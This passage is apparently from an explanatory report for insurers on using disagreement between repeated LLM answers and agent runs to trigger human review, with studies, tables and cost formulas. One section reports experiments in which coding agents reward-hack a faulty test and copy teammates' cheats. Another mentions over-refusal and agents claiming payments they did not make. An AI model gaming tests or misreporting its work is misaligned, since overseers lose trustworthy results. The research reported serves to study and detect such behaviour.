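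The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by two to ten times as much as a probability changed when Imel and Qi reworded the claim. The word "not" can't be the whole explanation, because the main test used positive statements such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue". Repeating the questions and averaging the answers didn't remove the discrepancy. But when the models could see evidence about the outcome, 215 of 288 pairs from Qwen and 210 of 288 from Llama added up to exactly 1.

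Qwen also judged 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation, which should add up to 1, added up to 1.35 on average when the claim was true and 1.02 when it was false. The average for false claims was close to 1 only because totals above and below 1 cancelled out. The total for a typical false claim was still off by 0.29.

These results come from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Part of the discrepancy may be because the models had trouble with the other agents' numbers, which an insurance question would not contain. Imel and Qi also didn't test whether answers with a large discrepancy were more often wrong.

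An insurer can repair a discrepancy by averaging the first probability with one minus the second. For the ankle bite, that gives (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55. If the original two probabilities add up to a total that differs from 1 by d, the repair lowers the squared error, averaged over the two wordings, by d²/4, whichever verdict is right. Here d is 0.3, so the error falls by 0.0225. The repaired probability can still be worse than the better of the two originals. After five rounds of the simulation, it beat the better wording for only one of the three models. An insurer that makes this repair should also keep a record of the original discrepancy, because the repaired pair adds up to 1 and can no longer be used to flag a possible error.

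The check requires one extra call and a carefully written opposite. "The policy pays" and "the police exclusion applies" are not opposites, because the policy might refuse the claim for another reason. The check also misses any error that is consistent across both answers. A model that gives the ankle bite a 5% chance of cover and a 95% chance of refusal passes, even if the policy covers the bite. A model that answers 50% to everything also passes.

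### Does inconsistency predict forecast error?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten logical rules. One of them concerns conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B, if A happens) = P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of a severe storm this winter and a 50% chance that claims will exceed €10 million if the storm comes. It should then give a 20% chance that both will happen. If it gives 30%, its forecasts conflict, even though nobody yet knows the outcome.

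Paleka and colleagues scored each conflict by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecasts. They counted a conflict as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the rule for opposites in 58% of cases and the rule for rewordings, which should receive equal probabilities, in 56%. Opposites were therefore hardly more revealing than rewordings, unlike in Imel and Qi's test. Differences between runs may account for much of both figures.

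The next table shows how strongly forecasters' average inconsistency correlated with their average squared error. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewordings get equal probabilities | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" is compatible with A and with B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
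| Conditional probabilities multiply correctly | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same, for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules did best on both sets of questions, perhaps partly because they are harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster that assigns 50% to everything passes the tests for opposites and rewordings, but it fails the conditional test because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

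The correlations are across forecasters, so they may help someone to choose between two models before outcomes are known, but not to decide which of one model's forecasts to check. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Errors on a general-knowledge test correlated with forecast errors on the same two sets of questions at 0.55 and 0.38.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted a model's probabilities to reduce conflicts between them. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate, nor more consistent on the other rules. The checks also require more model calls than asking a question and its opposite. The conditional rule takes three forecasts per question, and Paleka and colleagues had one model write the linked questions and used another call to check that the logic held.

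Asking another model or asking the opposite question doesn't give a model facts that are missing from the original question. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test were about a 2014 resolution whose text the models didn't receive, and only one of the 15 models' 30 answers to them was right.

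## Do differences between repeated runs warn that an AI agent will fail?

An AI agent that handles a claim from start to finish might open the customer's email, look up the policy, check the hospital bill, reach a verdict and send a reply. Two runs can take these steps in different orders and reach the same correct verdict, so different paths don't necessarily mean something went wrong. Two runs can also both wrongly reject the claim because they opened an outdated policy early on and reasoned correctly from it. Anyone who compares runs has to decide whether to compare the final answers, the actions or both.

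Confidence scores for single steps are a poor substitute for comparing repeated runs. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time at each of ten steps. About 60% of runs will be free of mistakes if the mistakes are independent, 95% if they all fall in the same runs, and 50% if no two fall in the same run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that errors at different steps of a run are related. They also point out that a confidence score for the last step comes too late to prevent an earlier mistake.

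### Four models, ten runs each

Mehta tested whether variation between runs predicts failure in agents using GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The agents could search for document titles, open a document or submit an answer. Each of the 200 questions required facts from two of ten paragraphs, and the other eight were distractions.

The table shows accuracy on consistent tasks (at most two distinct sequences of actions in ten runs) and inconsistent ones (four or more). Each model's AUROC is for the measure of variation that worked best for it.

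| Model | Consistent tasks: accuracy | Inconsistent tasks: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

Variation between runs was a useful warning for all four models, though the AUROCs are slightly inflated because Mehta picked the best measure for each model using the same questions he evaluated it on. On half of the questions, he also asked three of the agents how confident they were. Their stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for variation between runs.

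He then simulated a review trigger that accepts an answer only when three runs agree on it. The last column of the next table follows from his other figures.

| Model | Accuracy: one run | Accuracy: majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage | Share of wrong majority answers sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 67% |
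| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 38% |

For three of the models, accepted answers were 6 to 14 percentage points more accurate than a single run. For Gemini the gain was 1.2 points, a result that Mehta leaves out of his abstract. People reviewing Gemini's answers would have received 35% of the tasks and found 38% of the errors, hardly more than in a random sample of the same size.

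That is compatible with Gemini having the highest AUROC, because the AUROC is based on the number of distinct paths, whereas the trigger compares answers. Gemini's different paths probably often led to the same wrong answer. Its ten runs followed at most two paths on 61% of the tasks, and its majority answer was right on 85% of those. A trigger based on paths would therefore have worked about as well for Gemini as the answer-based one did for the others, although it would have needed ten runs.

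A technical setting can also create false agreement. In Mehta's Gemini tests, the service he used returned identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs, even at a temperature of 0.7, which should produce variation. The runs varied only after he changed a second sampling setting.

### Hard questions and repeated errors

Some of the link between consistency and accuracy arises because easy questions produce both. Mehta controlled for each question's difficulty, using the average accuracy of all four models as the measure. The remaining correlation between the number of distinct sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

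Mehta attributes this to Claude being consistent and right on 68% of the tasks, which left little variation to explain. The control may also be too strict. A model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so adjusting for difficulty removes some of the variation in accuracy that consistency is supposed to predict. A trigger that only detects hard questions would still be useful to an insurer that can't recognise them in advance, though an insurer that already knows which claims are hard would have less reason to pay for repeated runs of Claude.

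The trigger's other weakness is that it misses errors the agent repeats across runs. On 5.5% to 10% of tasks, depending on the model, the runs were consistent but the majority answer was wrong. These tasks made up 61% of Claude's errors, about 46% of GPT-5's, 32% of Gemini's and 25% of Llama's. Claude was the most accurate of the four models but had the largest share of errors that the trigger would miss.

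Some of these errors were grading mistakes. Among the 36 hardest questions, Mehta found 52 cases in which a model was consistent but marked wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had given the right answer in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Only one person made these judgements, but they suggest that repeated errors were somewhat rarer than the main figures imply.

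At 95% confidence, Mehta's bound on the sampling error in the agreement rate widens from ±0.43 for ten runs to ±0.78 for three. Three matching answers therefore guarantee only that the agent would give its most common answer at least 22% of the time. This is no help on a yes-or-no question, where the more common verdict always has at least half. The bound is loose, but three runs are weak evidence by any calculation, because an answer that an agent gives on 37% of its attempts will come up three times in a row about once in twenty tries. The case for a three-run trigger depends on the accuracy that Mehta measured, since the bound provides no useful guarantee.

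### Why voting adds little and filtering helps

Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points. With ten runs, the gain reached 4.4 points for Llama, while Gemini became slightly less accurate. Mehta contrasts these results with the 5 to 17 points that earlier researchers gained from voting on reasoning problems that a model answers in one go. He argues that an agent's early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, determines everything that follows, so its errors tend to recur.

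Voting can correct a mistake only if the right answer is the most common one, but flagging disagreement for human review works whenever the runs differ. If an agent finds the current policy in two runs out of five and an outdated one in the other three, the majority answer will be wrong, but the disagreement is still enough to send the claim to a specialist.

The comparison is biased towards filtering, though, because voting answers every question, while the three-run trigger left out 38% to 46% of them for the three models it helped. The trigger's gain in accuracy is real only if the people who receive those questions answer them correctly.

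### Comparing decisions made in the same situation

Counting distinct sequences treats two runs as different even if one merely contains an extra harmless step. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, instead compare what the runs do when they are in the same situation. Their program records ten runs and merges matching situations, which include what the agent has already learned or done. For each situation, it calculates the share of pairs of runs that took the same action. The overall score is

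consistency = sum over situations of (runs that reached it × share of pairs that agree) / total actions in all runs

A situation that only one run reached adds nothing to the top of the fraction, so wandering off alone lowers the score.

In one test, an agent had to put a salt shaker on a cabinet in a simulated house. Five runs began by looking around, and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 made the same first move, so that decision had an agreement score of 0.44. All ten runs later reached another countertop and took the same actions from there, so those decisions scored 1. If we instead counted distinct sequences of actions from start to finish, there would be at least three, even though every run succeeded.

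Ma and colleagues tested the score on three models and three sets of tasks. The table gives average AUROCs for predicting whether at least half of the ten runs would succeed.

| Measure | Household tasks | Tasks in phone-style apps | Online shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action in the same situation | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
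| Same details at the same step | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Number of distinct sequences | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The new measure did best on average, but Mehta's count was no better than guessing on the app tasks. Stated confidence did better here than any of the older consistency measures, but Mehta found the reverse, so neither method is safer in general.

The length of the runs may partly explain the household result. Failed household tasks took 46 to 48 steps on average, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones took 15 to 23. A single run that reaches the limit already suggests failure, and Ma and colleagues did not include run length alone among the methods they compared.

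On the shopping tasks, the agent searched, opened a product, chose options and bought something in almost every run. On some tasks, the runs were highly consistent even though all ten failed. Ma and colleagues warn against authorising consequential actions on the basis of consistency alone.

It is also unclear how closely actions have to match. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, ten times each. When the runs mostly used the same tools in the same order, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when they didn't. Whether the runs gave those tools the same details, such as search terms, had no reliable link with success. But in the household tests, where up to 60% of actions were "go to", including details such as the destination raised the average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.93. An insurer whose agent issues payments would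 have to compare at least the amount and the recipient.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, found that no measure was reliable across five models and four sets of customer-service and other tool-using tasks. One measure, based on a separate model's judgment of whether two runs reached the same outcome, had an AUROC of 0.87 for one model on airline tasks but 0.34 for another on telecom tasks, where matching runs more often indicated failure. The second model succeeded on only 11% of its tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so by design an agent that always fails also gets the maximum score.

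### What repeated runs cost

Three runs cost about three times as much as one. Mehta's figure of 3 to 15 cents per question is for agents that took four or five steps on average. On programming tasks, GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and Gemini 81.8, so three Gemini runs would take about 245 steps. Mehta recorded success or failure for only ten of the 50 programming tasks, so it isn't known whether the extra runs would have given useful warnings. Ma and colleagues spent about $245 running GPT-5.4-mini, or roughly 50 cents for ten runs of one task.

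Instead of repeating the run, one can show the agent a record of its finished run and ask whether it succeeded, which takes only one extra call. When Bouchard and Chauhan took the best measure of each kind for each model and task set, the average AUROC was 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for comparing actions, which required three more runs.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Repeating a run is harmless if the agent only reads documents, as Mehta's agents did. But five runs of an agent that pays claims could pay the customer five times, and Yagubyan mentions duplicate emails and conflicting calendar entries. Runs that change a shared database are also not independent. If the agent marks a claim as rejected in the first run, it may read that entry in the second and reject the claim again.

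Undoing each run before starting the next is often impossible. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), exact restoration requires that the earlier state be fully recorded, that the agent be able to restore it without another person's help, and that no outsider have seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. Even where undoing is possible, few systems support it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counts only 27 works out of 435 that offer any way to reverse an agent's decisions and their effects.

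Irreversible actions are a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents using the company's models and classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not tell which were only simulated. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, about a third of 50-action runs would contain at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers.

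An insurer can instead run the agent several times in a copy of its systems that sends no real emails or payments. Many of these experiments used a similar setup. But a copy has no real customers to answer the agent's questions, so Bouchard and Chauhan had another language model play that part. If that model is more cooperative than real customers, the runs may agree in the copy but go wrong in real use.

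Another workaround is to stop before each action and ask the agent several times what it would do next, without letting it act. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o mini on 50 airline tasks, and the AUROC was at most 0.59, versus 0.65 for their best comparison of whole runs. The model succeeded on only 12 tasks, so the difference could be chance. Still, there is reason to expect a weak signal, because once an agent has opened the wrong policy, its next action may be obvious, and it will choose the same one every time.

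Early disagreement is also a weak warning. Yagubyan found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps and suggested monitoring those steps. In Mehta's data, though, agreement at the second step predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. The better scores require finished runs, and by then an agent working on real systems has already taken actions such as sending emails. Bouchard and Chauhan caution that using such a score as a safety gate without testing it on the same model and tasks may give false assurance.

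### Agents that see one another's work

The runs discussed so far each started afresh. Companies also use teams of agents that read and build on each other's work. In these teams, agreement may just be copying. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads in such teams. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They were told not to use tricks, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, and to report any task they could not complete.

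In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams saw their teammates' earlier programs in a shared file, which marked a program as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agreement between agents is less informative when they can see each other's work, as a rough calculation shows. If three agents work separately and each has a 7% chance of cheating, all three will cheat about once in 2,900 tasks. If the other two see the first one's program, and each has a 94% chance of following an accepted cheat, all three will cheat about once in 16 tasks. The three matching results look the same in both cases, but in the second they mostly reflect the first agent's decision.

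Comparing the text of the agents' work might not reveal that they copied a cheat. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so the programs differed but shared the same fault. Catching the first cheat also did not fully protect the other agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Without any accepted label, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

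These experiments used one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. No agent cheated on a second problem in the networks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating can pass between agents, although different models copied the most. Neither study tested whether an honest mistake, such as misreading a policy, spreads the same way. An insurer that wants to count several agents' verdicts as separate evidence can avoid the problem by recording each verdict before any agent sees the others' work.

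## How should a trigger for human review be set and tested?

A review trigger is worthwhile only if it improves the answers that reach customers. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) separates three easily confused achievements. A warning score can rank wrong answers above right ones, which AUROC measures. A system can withhold the answers with the worst scores, leaving fewer errors among those it sends. This happened with most of Mehta's agents when he accepted only answers on which three runs agreed. A second look can turn wrong answers into right ones. A score may be useful for ranking or withholding answers without leading to any corrections. For example, an insurer that withholds 200 doubtful replies still has to answer those 200 customers.

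Sethi gives a formula for the accuracy that a second look adds:

change in accuracy = share of answers flagged × (e × r − (1 − e) × h)

Here e is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r is the share of those wrong answers that the second look corrects, and h is the share of flagged correct answers that it makes wrong. Sethi wrote the formula for a program that replaces one model answer with another, but it works equally well for a claims specialist. The trigger determines e and how many answers the specialist sees, while r and h depend on the specialist.

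The same trigger, with the same AUROC, can raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, depending on who reviews the flagged answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the trigger flags 60 of these along with 150 right ones. A specialist who corrects 80% of the flagged errors and wrongly changes 2% of the flagged right answers makes 48 corrections and 3 new mistakes, which raises accuracy from 90% to 94.5%. A specialist who corrects 30% and wrongly changes 12% makes 18 corrections and 18 new mistakes, so the insurer pays for 210 reviews and accuracy stays at 90%.

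### An excellent warning score that changed nothing

Sethi observed such a gap in a small simulated house, where an agent built on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, had to find, move and examine objects. Before each action, a program gave the model three rewordings of the prompt. If fewer than half of them produced the same action, the program sampled a new action from the model. The average agreement over a run predicted, with an AUROC of 0.990, which of 30 tasks would succeed. But the agent succeeded on the same 11 tasks with and without the check, and it used about 4.6 times as many model calls with the check.

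The replacement came from the model that had just failed, so it may have been no better than the original. The check may also have replaced very few actions, but Sethi did not record how often it did so in this experiment. A person might have used the score much better, because the runs with the lowest agreement included nearly all 19 failures and few successes. The result is therefore a reason for caution about letting a model correct itself when its answers vary, but only weak evidence against human review.

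A test on medical literature supports the same conclusion. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) describes a model that decided which research papers belonged in eight reviews of drugs. The model's first response showed uncertainty on 22.2% of the papers, and a second pass by the same model on those papers changed no decisions. The paper recommends sending such cases to a person.

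### A test needs enough errors

Human review can improve only answers that were wrong to begin with, so the number of initial errors limits what any test of a trigger can show. In a second experiment, Sethi gave 60 school mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which got 56 right, so even a perfect correction method could have improved only four answers.

Four improvements would not have been statistically significant, so the experiment could not have shown that a correction method worked, however good it was. If a method has no real effect, each changed outcome is equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration, so the chance that four changes all go the same way is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. Six changes in the same direction are needed to bring that chance below the usual 5%. The rewording checks never replaced an answer, and the only improvement under them was on a problem where the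 model also gave different answers to an identical prompt.

An insurer can do this calculation before paying for a test. If its trigger flags 60% of errors and its specialists fix 80% of those, six corrections require about 12 or 13 initial errors. That takes about 125 answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and 1,250 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. Both figures are minimums, because the number of errors in a sample varies and specialists may change some correct answers to wrong ones. Sethi also recommends reporting how often the trigger fired, because a test in which it never fires does not test the trigger.

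### A steadier model can leave more errors unread

In the example of 1,000 answers, the trigger leaves 790 unflagged, and 40 of them (5.1%) are wrong. If the insurer switches to a new version of the model that is just as accurate but whose answers change less across rephrasings, the same trigger could flag only 20 wrong answers and 50 right ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 100 | 100 |
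| Answers sent to reviewers | 210 | 70 |
| Share of reviewed answers that are wrong | 29% | 29% |
| Wrong answers among those nobody reads | 40 of 790 (5.1%) | 80 of 930 (8.6%) |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The reviewers now receive a third as many cases, and the same proportion of those are real errors, so they cannot detect the change from the cases they review. A manager who counted flags might conclude that the model had improved. Yet even if reviewers fix every error they receive, twice as many wrong answers now reach customers. Ding's comparison suggests that this can happen in practice, since GPT-4.1 was steadier than GPT-4.1 mini on science questions but no more accurate.

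A test can also miss disagreement by chance. A model that gives its main answer on 80% of attempts has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of giving it five times in a row. If that answer is wrong, a rule that accepts only unanimous answers will accept the error a third of the time. Ten attempts would cut this to 11% but take twice the compute.

### Random checks of answers that agree

Someone has to read some of the unflagged answers to learn how many are wrong. The insurer can draw a random sample from all of them, including those with perfect agreement, and have specialists check the sample against the policy.

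A sample without errors still leaves room for some. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Sethi uses the same formula to show how large an effect a test without any changed outcomes could have missed.

| Checks, all without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
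|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In the example above, 300 checks would find about 15 errors with the old version and 26 with the new one. Either result would refute a claim that accepted answers are 99% accurate. Confirming that the error rate had risen would be harder, because chance typically moves each count by four or five. The insurer might need several rounds of checks to be sure.

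*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a check of this kind on facts that a model had extracted from plans for clinical trials. Experts reviewed the 40 items in which the model had the least confidence and confirmed 35 of them. They also confirmed all 24 items in a random sample of the rest. That sample was too small to show that the rest were much safer, because 24 items without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 11.7%, hardly lower than the 12.5% found among the 40 low-confidence items.

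The formula also assumes that the checker notices every error. If specialists notice only one error in three, 300 checks that find no errors are compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

### Choosing how much to review

The simplest way to set a trigger is to decide how many cases people can read and give them that many, choosing the cases with the most disagreement. In an early example, *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) divided the work of labelling texts between people and GPT-3.5. They put each text to the model in seven ways, including a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false question and a leading question. They calculated the entropy of the seven answers, gave people the texts whose answers varied most and kept the model's majority label for the others.

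Li and colleagues judged the labels by training a small classifier on them and measuring its F1 score, which combines how many cases of each kind the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that kind. On news topics, the classifier scored 88.2 both when people labelled everything and when the model labelled the 40% of cases where its answers were steadiest, but 85.8 when the model labelled a random 40%. On opinions about abortion in tweets, having the model label the steadiest 40% lowered the score from 60.2 to 55.1, so an amount of human review that is enough for one task may be too little for another.

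Using seven different prompts divided the work better than repeating one prompt in 22 of 24 comparisons. Repeating the prompt usually produced the same answer every time, which left most texts tied at zero entropy. But Li and colleagues treated the human labels as correct, so their test could not reveal mistakes by the people who received the difficult texts.

Tied scores are a problem for any rule with a fixed review budget. In one of Sethi's tests, keeping the 30 most consistent of 50 mathematics answers appeared to give 100% accuracy. But the cut-off fell inside a group of eight answers with equal scores, and a different order within that group could have lowered the accuracy to 96.7%. An insurer whose cut-off falls among tied cases should choose which of them to review at random, or review them all.

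### Weighing the cost of reviews and errors

A fixed budget doesn't account for the cost of an error. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) set a threshold that minimises the total cost of reviews and missed errors. They studied content moderation, where a model decides whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. Most of them work for Zefr, a company that uses such systems. They considered repeated answers too expensive at the scale of content moderation, so they trained a second, simple model to predict the first model's errors from its token probabilities and stated confidence.

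In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected cost = cost of an error × errors accepted + cost of a review × answers reviewed

Bachar and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on cases they had set aside, chose the one with the lowest cost and then tested it on new cases. Their printed formula subtracts the cost of an error each time a reviewer catches one. Since a caught error already drops out of the first term, this counts the benefit twice and favours more review than the costs justify. They also assume that reviewers correct every error sent to them.

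Combining the costs with Sethi's formula removes that assumption. A review pays for itself when

(e × r − (1 − e) × h) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a review costs €5, a wrong answer costs €50, and specialists fix every error without making any correct answer wrong. In the example with the old model version, before subtracting the cost of the review, reviewing a flagged answer saves €14.29 on average and reviewing an unflagged one saves €2.53, so the insurer should review only flagged answers. If specialists fix only 30% of the errors they see, reviewing a flagged answer saves €4.29, which is less than the review costs. If specialists fix every error but a wrong answer costs €200, reviewing an unflagged answer saves €10.13, so the insurer should review every answer and doesn't need the trigger.

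The system that Bachar and colleagues built also records the reason for uncertainty. The model can mark the evidence as inconclusive, for instance because a transcript is missing, or mark the case as not covered by the rules. Cases with inconclusive evidence go to a senior reviewer, while gaps in the rules prompt a change to the rules. An insurer could similarly separate emails that leave out a fact from policies with an unclear clause, because reviewers would keep getting the same question about the clause until someone clarified the wording.

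### A threshold with a guarantee

An insurer may prefer to limit the error rate directly. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to do this for models that judge which of two texts is better. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerated risk, δ, that the chosen threshold will miss that target. The method promises that

P(model agrees with people, given that its confidence is above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

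with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It starts with the strictest threshold and works downwards through a set of cases that people have already labelled. At each step it calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the accepted cases, and it stops before that limit exceeds α.

For an insurer, α could be 5% and δ 10%. Suppose that on 500 claims with known answers, the model gives five matching verdicts on 200, of which 4 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, and its upper limit at 90% confidence is about 4%, which is below α, so this threshold passes. Also accepting claims with four matching verdicts would raise the total to 300 accepted claims and 12 errors. The observed rate of 4% is still below α, but its upper limit is about 5.9%, so the insurer must keep the stricter threshold.

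This margin for sampling error matters a lot. Jung and colleagues randomly split their data 1,000 times into 500 labelled cases and a test set, and counted how often each method met its target on the test set. They used one collection of summaries and one of chatbot conversations. Their own method tries two cheaper models before GPT-4, with a separate threshold for each.

| Method | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: met the 90% target | Chats: coverage | Chats: met the 85% target |
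|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, using the target itself as the threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled cases | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models, with a margin for sampling error | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Treating a model's confidence as a true probability almost always failed on the chats. Even a threshold that met the target on 500 labelled cases missed it on new cases about half the time.

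The confidence score in the last row is close to an agreement rate. The model judges each pair of texts five times, each time after seeing examples of a different simulated person's preferences, and its confidence falls when the five judgements conflict. For GPT-4 on the summaries, this score had an AUROC of only 0.755. The guarantee holds even with a poor score, which reduces coverage by sending more cases to people but doesn't let more errors through.

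The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the future ones to come from the same source. Five hundred claims from a quiet spring may not represent the claims after an autumn storm. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by taking the labelled cases and the test cases from different chatbots, and the method still met its target in more than 90% of trials. A new kind of claim could be a much larger change. The guarantee also covers only the average over all accepted cases. An insurer could meet its 5% limit while getting every claim from police officers wrong, if there were few such claims.

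A threshold tested on many cases can still need recalibration in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system for reading mammograms on 115,973 past cases from five British screening services. When 12 sites ran the system on 9,266 new cases, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibration. An insurer should therefore refit its threshold for each model and each type of question, and again whenever the supplier updates the model. If it keeps using the old threshold in the meantime, random checks are its main protection.

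### What should reach the reviewer?

Disagreement can also be one of several reasons for review. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to label how AI agents behave in long office tasks. Each run gets one of five labels, such as "safe completion" for a permitted task the agent finished or "over-refusal" for one it wrongly declined.

A program first checks the records of what the agent did, including whether a tool worked and whether a file was transferred. Language models then judge only what the records can't settle, such as whether a refusal was justified. A person reviews the run if the models' verdicts differ materially, their confidence is low, or the evidence supports more than one reading. The reviewer receives the relevant rule, the disputed part of the conversation, the state of the system before and after, and the automated verdicts.

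The records take precedence over the agent's account. If an insurer's agent writes that it has paid a claim but no money has left the account, the claim is unpaid, no matter how many runs agree that it was settled. Asif and colleagues found that judging only the agent's final message matched the final label on 71% of runs, compared with 89% for checks of the records and 96% for those checks combined with model judges. The 96% is somewhat inflated because the final labels come largely from the same checks and judges. Also, no person reviews a run when all the automated evidence supports the same wrong label with high confidence.

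Showing reviewers the automated verdicts saves time but may influence their judgment. For random checks, it would be safer for a specialist to read the customer's email and the policy and reach a verdict before seeing the model's answer.

### How well do people handle flagged cases?

There is little field evidence on triggers based on rewording, but other kinds of AI review show how much the results depend on the reviewer. In 2025 Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they missed omissions about as often as false statements. If the insurer's specialists caught a third of the 60 errors they received under the old model version, 80 of the original 100 errors would still reach customers.

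Reviewers can do much better. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors may be easier to spot than a language model's, because they often produce sentences that make no sense, whereas a language model's false statements usually read well. An insurer can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by planting known ones among the flagged cases.

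*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest field study. It followed 461,818 women at 12 breast cancer screening sites in Germany, where two radiologists read every mammogram. For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used an AI system. The system based its alerts on a suspicion score for each scan, not on disagreement between repeated answers. It showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged a scan normal that the system rated highly suspicious, which made it harder for the radiologist to simply follow the system.

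Radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 scans and changed their assessment on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were right, so r in Sethi's formula remains unknown even in a study of this size. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

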